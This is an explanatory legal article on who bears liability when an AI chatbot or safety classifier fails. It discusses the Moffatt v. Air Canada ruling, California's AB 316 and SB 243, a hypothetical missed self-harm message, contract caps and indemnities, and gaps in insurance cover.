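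A Canadian decision shows how a court might respond to a deployer that blames its software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot told a customer he could apply for a bereavement discount after travelling. Air Canada refused to pay because its policy didn't allow this, and suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

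The homework firm would probably do no better than Air Canada if it blamed its classifier. But *Moffatt* was a small claim for money lost because of a misleading statement, and the tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts. The tribunal also didn't decide whether Air Canada could recover anything from any company that had supplied the chatbot.

California has since addressed the same point in AB 316, which took effect in January 2026. The law prevents a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still dispute causation or argue that someone else was at fault, so the homework firm and the classifier's provider could continue to blame each other.

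Another California law that took effect in January 2026, SB 243, requires deployers of companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, including referring them to crisis services. It doesn't impose a similar duty on the company that supplied the classifier. Someone injured by a violation can sue for the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. A chatbot that only explains algebra probably falls outside the law's definition of a companion, but one that remembers students and chats with them like a friend might not.

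### What courts have not decided about classifiers

No court seems to have published a ruling on how to divide liability between the provider of a safety classifier and a separate deployer, so several questions that could decide the student's case are still open.

Every classifier misses some messages, so one miss can't prove a defect. A court might compare the classifier with similar products, the provider's claims or parents' expectations. If the provider had published a 10% miss rate and independent tests had confirmed it, the family would struggle to show that the classifier performed worse than promised. They might still argue that 10% was too high for a product aimed at teenagers.

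Meta defines its "Self-Harm" category as covering content that encourages self-harm, so Meta could argue that the classifier was never meant to detect a student who confides that she wants to die. The student's family could reply that an ordinary developer would expect it to, given the category's name. A court would have to decide whether the name or the detailed definition mattered more.

Many deployers can't test a classifier, so it is unclear whether a provider does enough by telling them to. Courts have considered suppliers' reliance on buyers of asbestos and industrial chemicals, but not a provider's reliance on a five-person company that downloads a classifier. A provider's sales pages and knowledge of its customers could become important evidence.

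A correct flag does not guarantee that help will follow. The complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in California in August 2025, alleged that OpenAI's moderation system had flagged 377 of a teenager's messages for self-harm before his death. The alleged failure was in the response to those flags. Because OpenAI had built both the chatbot and the classifier, the complaint didn't raise how to divide liability between two companies.

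### How contracts change who bears the cost

The homework firm and the provider can agree in advance how to divide losses. A liability cap is the most the provider will pay the firm. Contracts for hosted services often set it at the previous twelve months' fees. An indemnity is a promise by one company to cover the other's losses from certain claims.

Suppose the family wins €1 million under the Directive, and a court would normally make the provider pay 30% and the firm 70%. The firm has €1 million of insurance. The family receives the full amount in every row below, but how much each company ends up paying depends on the contract.

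| Who pays the family first | Contract between the companies | Final cost to provider | Final cost to firm and its insurer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | No relevant terms | €300,000 | €700,000 |
| Provider | Firm indemnifies provider | €0 | €1,000,000 |
| Firm | No relevant terms | €300,000 | €700,000 |
| Firm | Provider's liability capped at €500 | €500 | €999,500 |
| Firm | Provider indemnifies firm | €1,000,000 | €0 |

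A provider can therefore lose a lawsuit to the family and recover everything from the firm. The firm can also pay for the provider's mistake and get back only a few months' fees. Both results assume that courts enforce the contract. German courts, for example, apply fairness rules to standard terms even between businesses, and may refuse to enforce a liability cap that covers injuries to people.

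An indemnity protects the provider only as far as the firm can pay. If the firm had no insurance and only €200,000, the provider would have to pay the remaining €800,000 even if the firm had promised to indemnify it. If the classifier were exempt open-source software, the family could collect only the firm's €200,000.

An American family might receive less even when both companies are liable. In Florida, each defendant normally pays only its own share. With the same shares and the same amounts in dollars, the family would collect $300,000 from the provider and $200,000 from the uninsured firm, which is half of the court's award.

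If the firm bought its classifier from a small software maker, the Directive lets it agree to waive its right to recover money from that maker after paying the family. To qualify, the start-up must have fewer than 50 employees and meet the EU's financial limits for a small enterprise. The family could still sue the start-up directly. The Directive has no express rule on whether a large provider such as Microsoft can obtain the same waiver, so this may depend on national law.

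The homework firm would have little power to negotiate any of this with a large vendor, and a downloaded model comes with a standard licence. Apache 2.0 doesn't generally require users to indemnify the developer, so if the family won damages from IBM, IBM would usually have to rely on ordinary law to recover a share from the firm.

### When insurance doesn't cover the claim

Insurance could save the firm from bankruptcy, but a policy bought for an ordinary software business may not cover this claim. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026), a notice to German insurance brokers, warns that the new law could leave businesses with gaps in their cover. Reed Smith advises companies to check whether their policies cover the Directive's wider scope, including software and psychological injury, and whether they exclude or limit cover for liabilities taken on by contract.

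That last limit matters if the firm has agreed to indemnify its provider. Its insurer might cover the €700,000 a court would normally make the firm bear, but refuse the other €300,000 because the firm owes it only under the contract.

Some policies also exclude AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. An insurer could argue that such an exclusion applies to the whole claim because the classifier is part of a chatbot that generates text, even though the classifier itself may return only the word "unsafe". Before signing an indemnity, the firm should ask its insurer in writing whether the policy covers a claim over a message about self-harm that the classifier missed.
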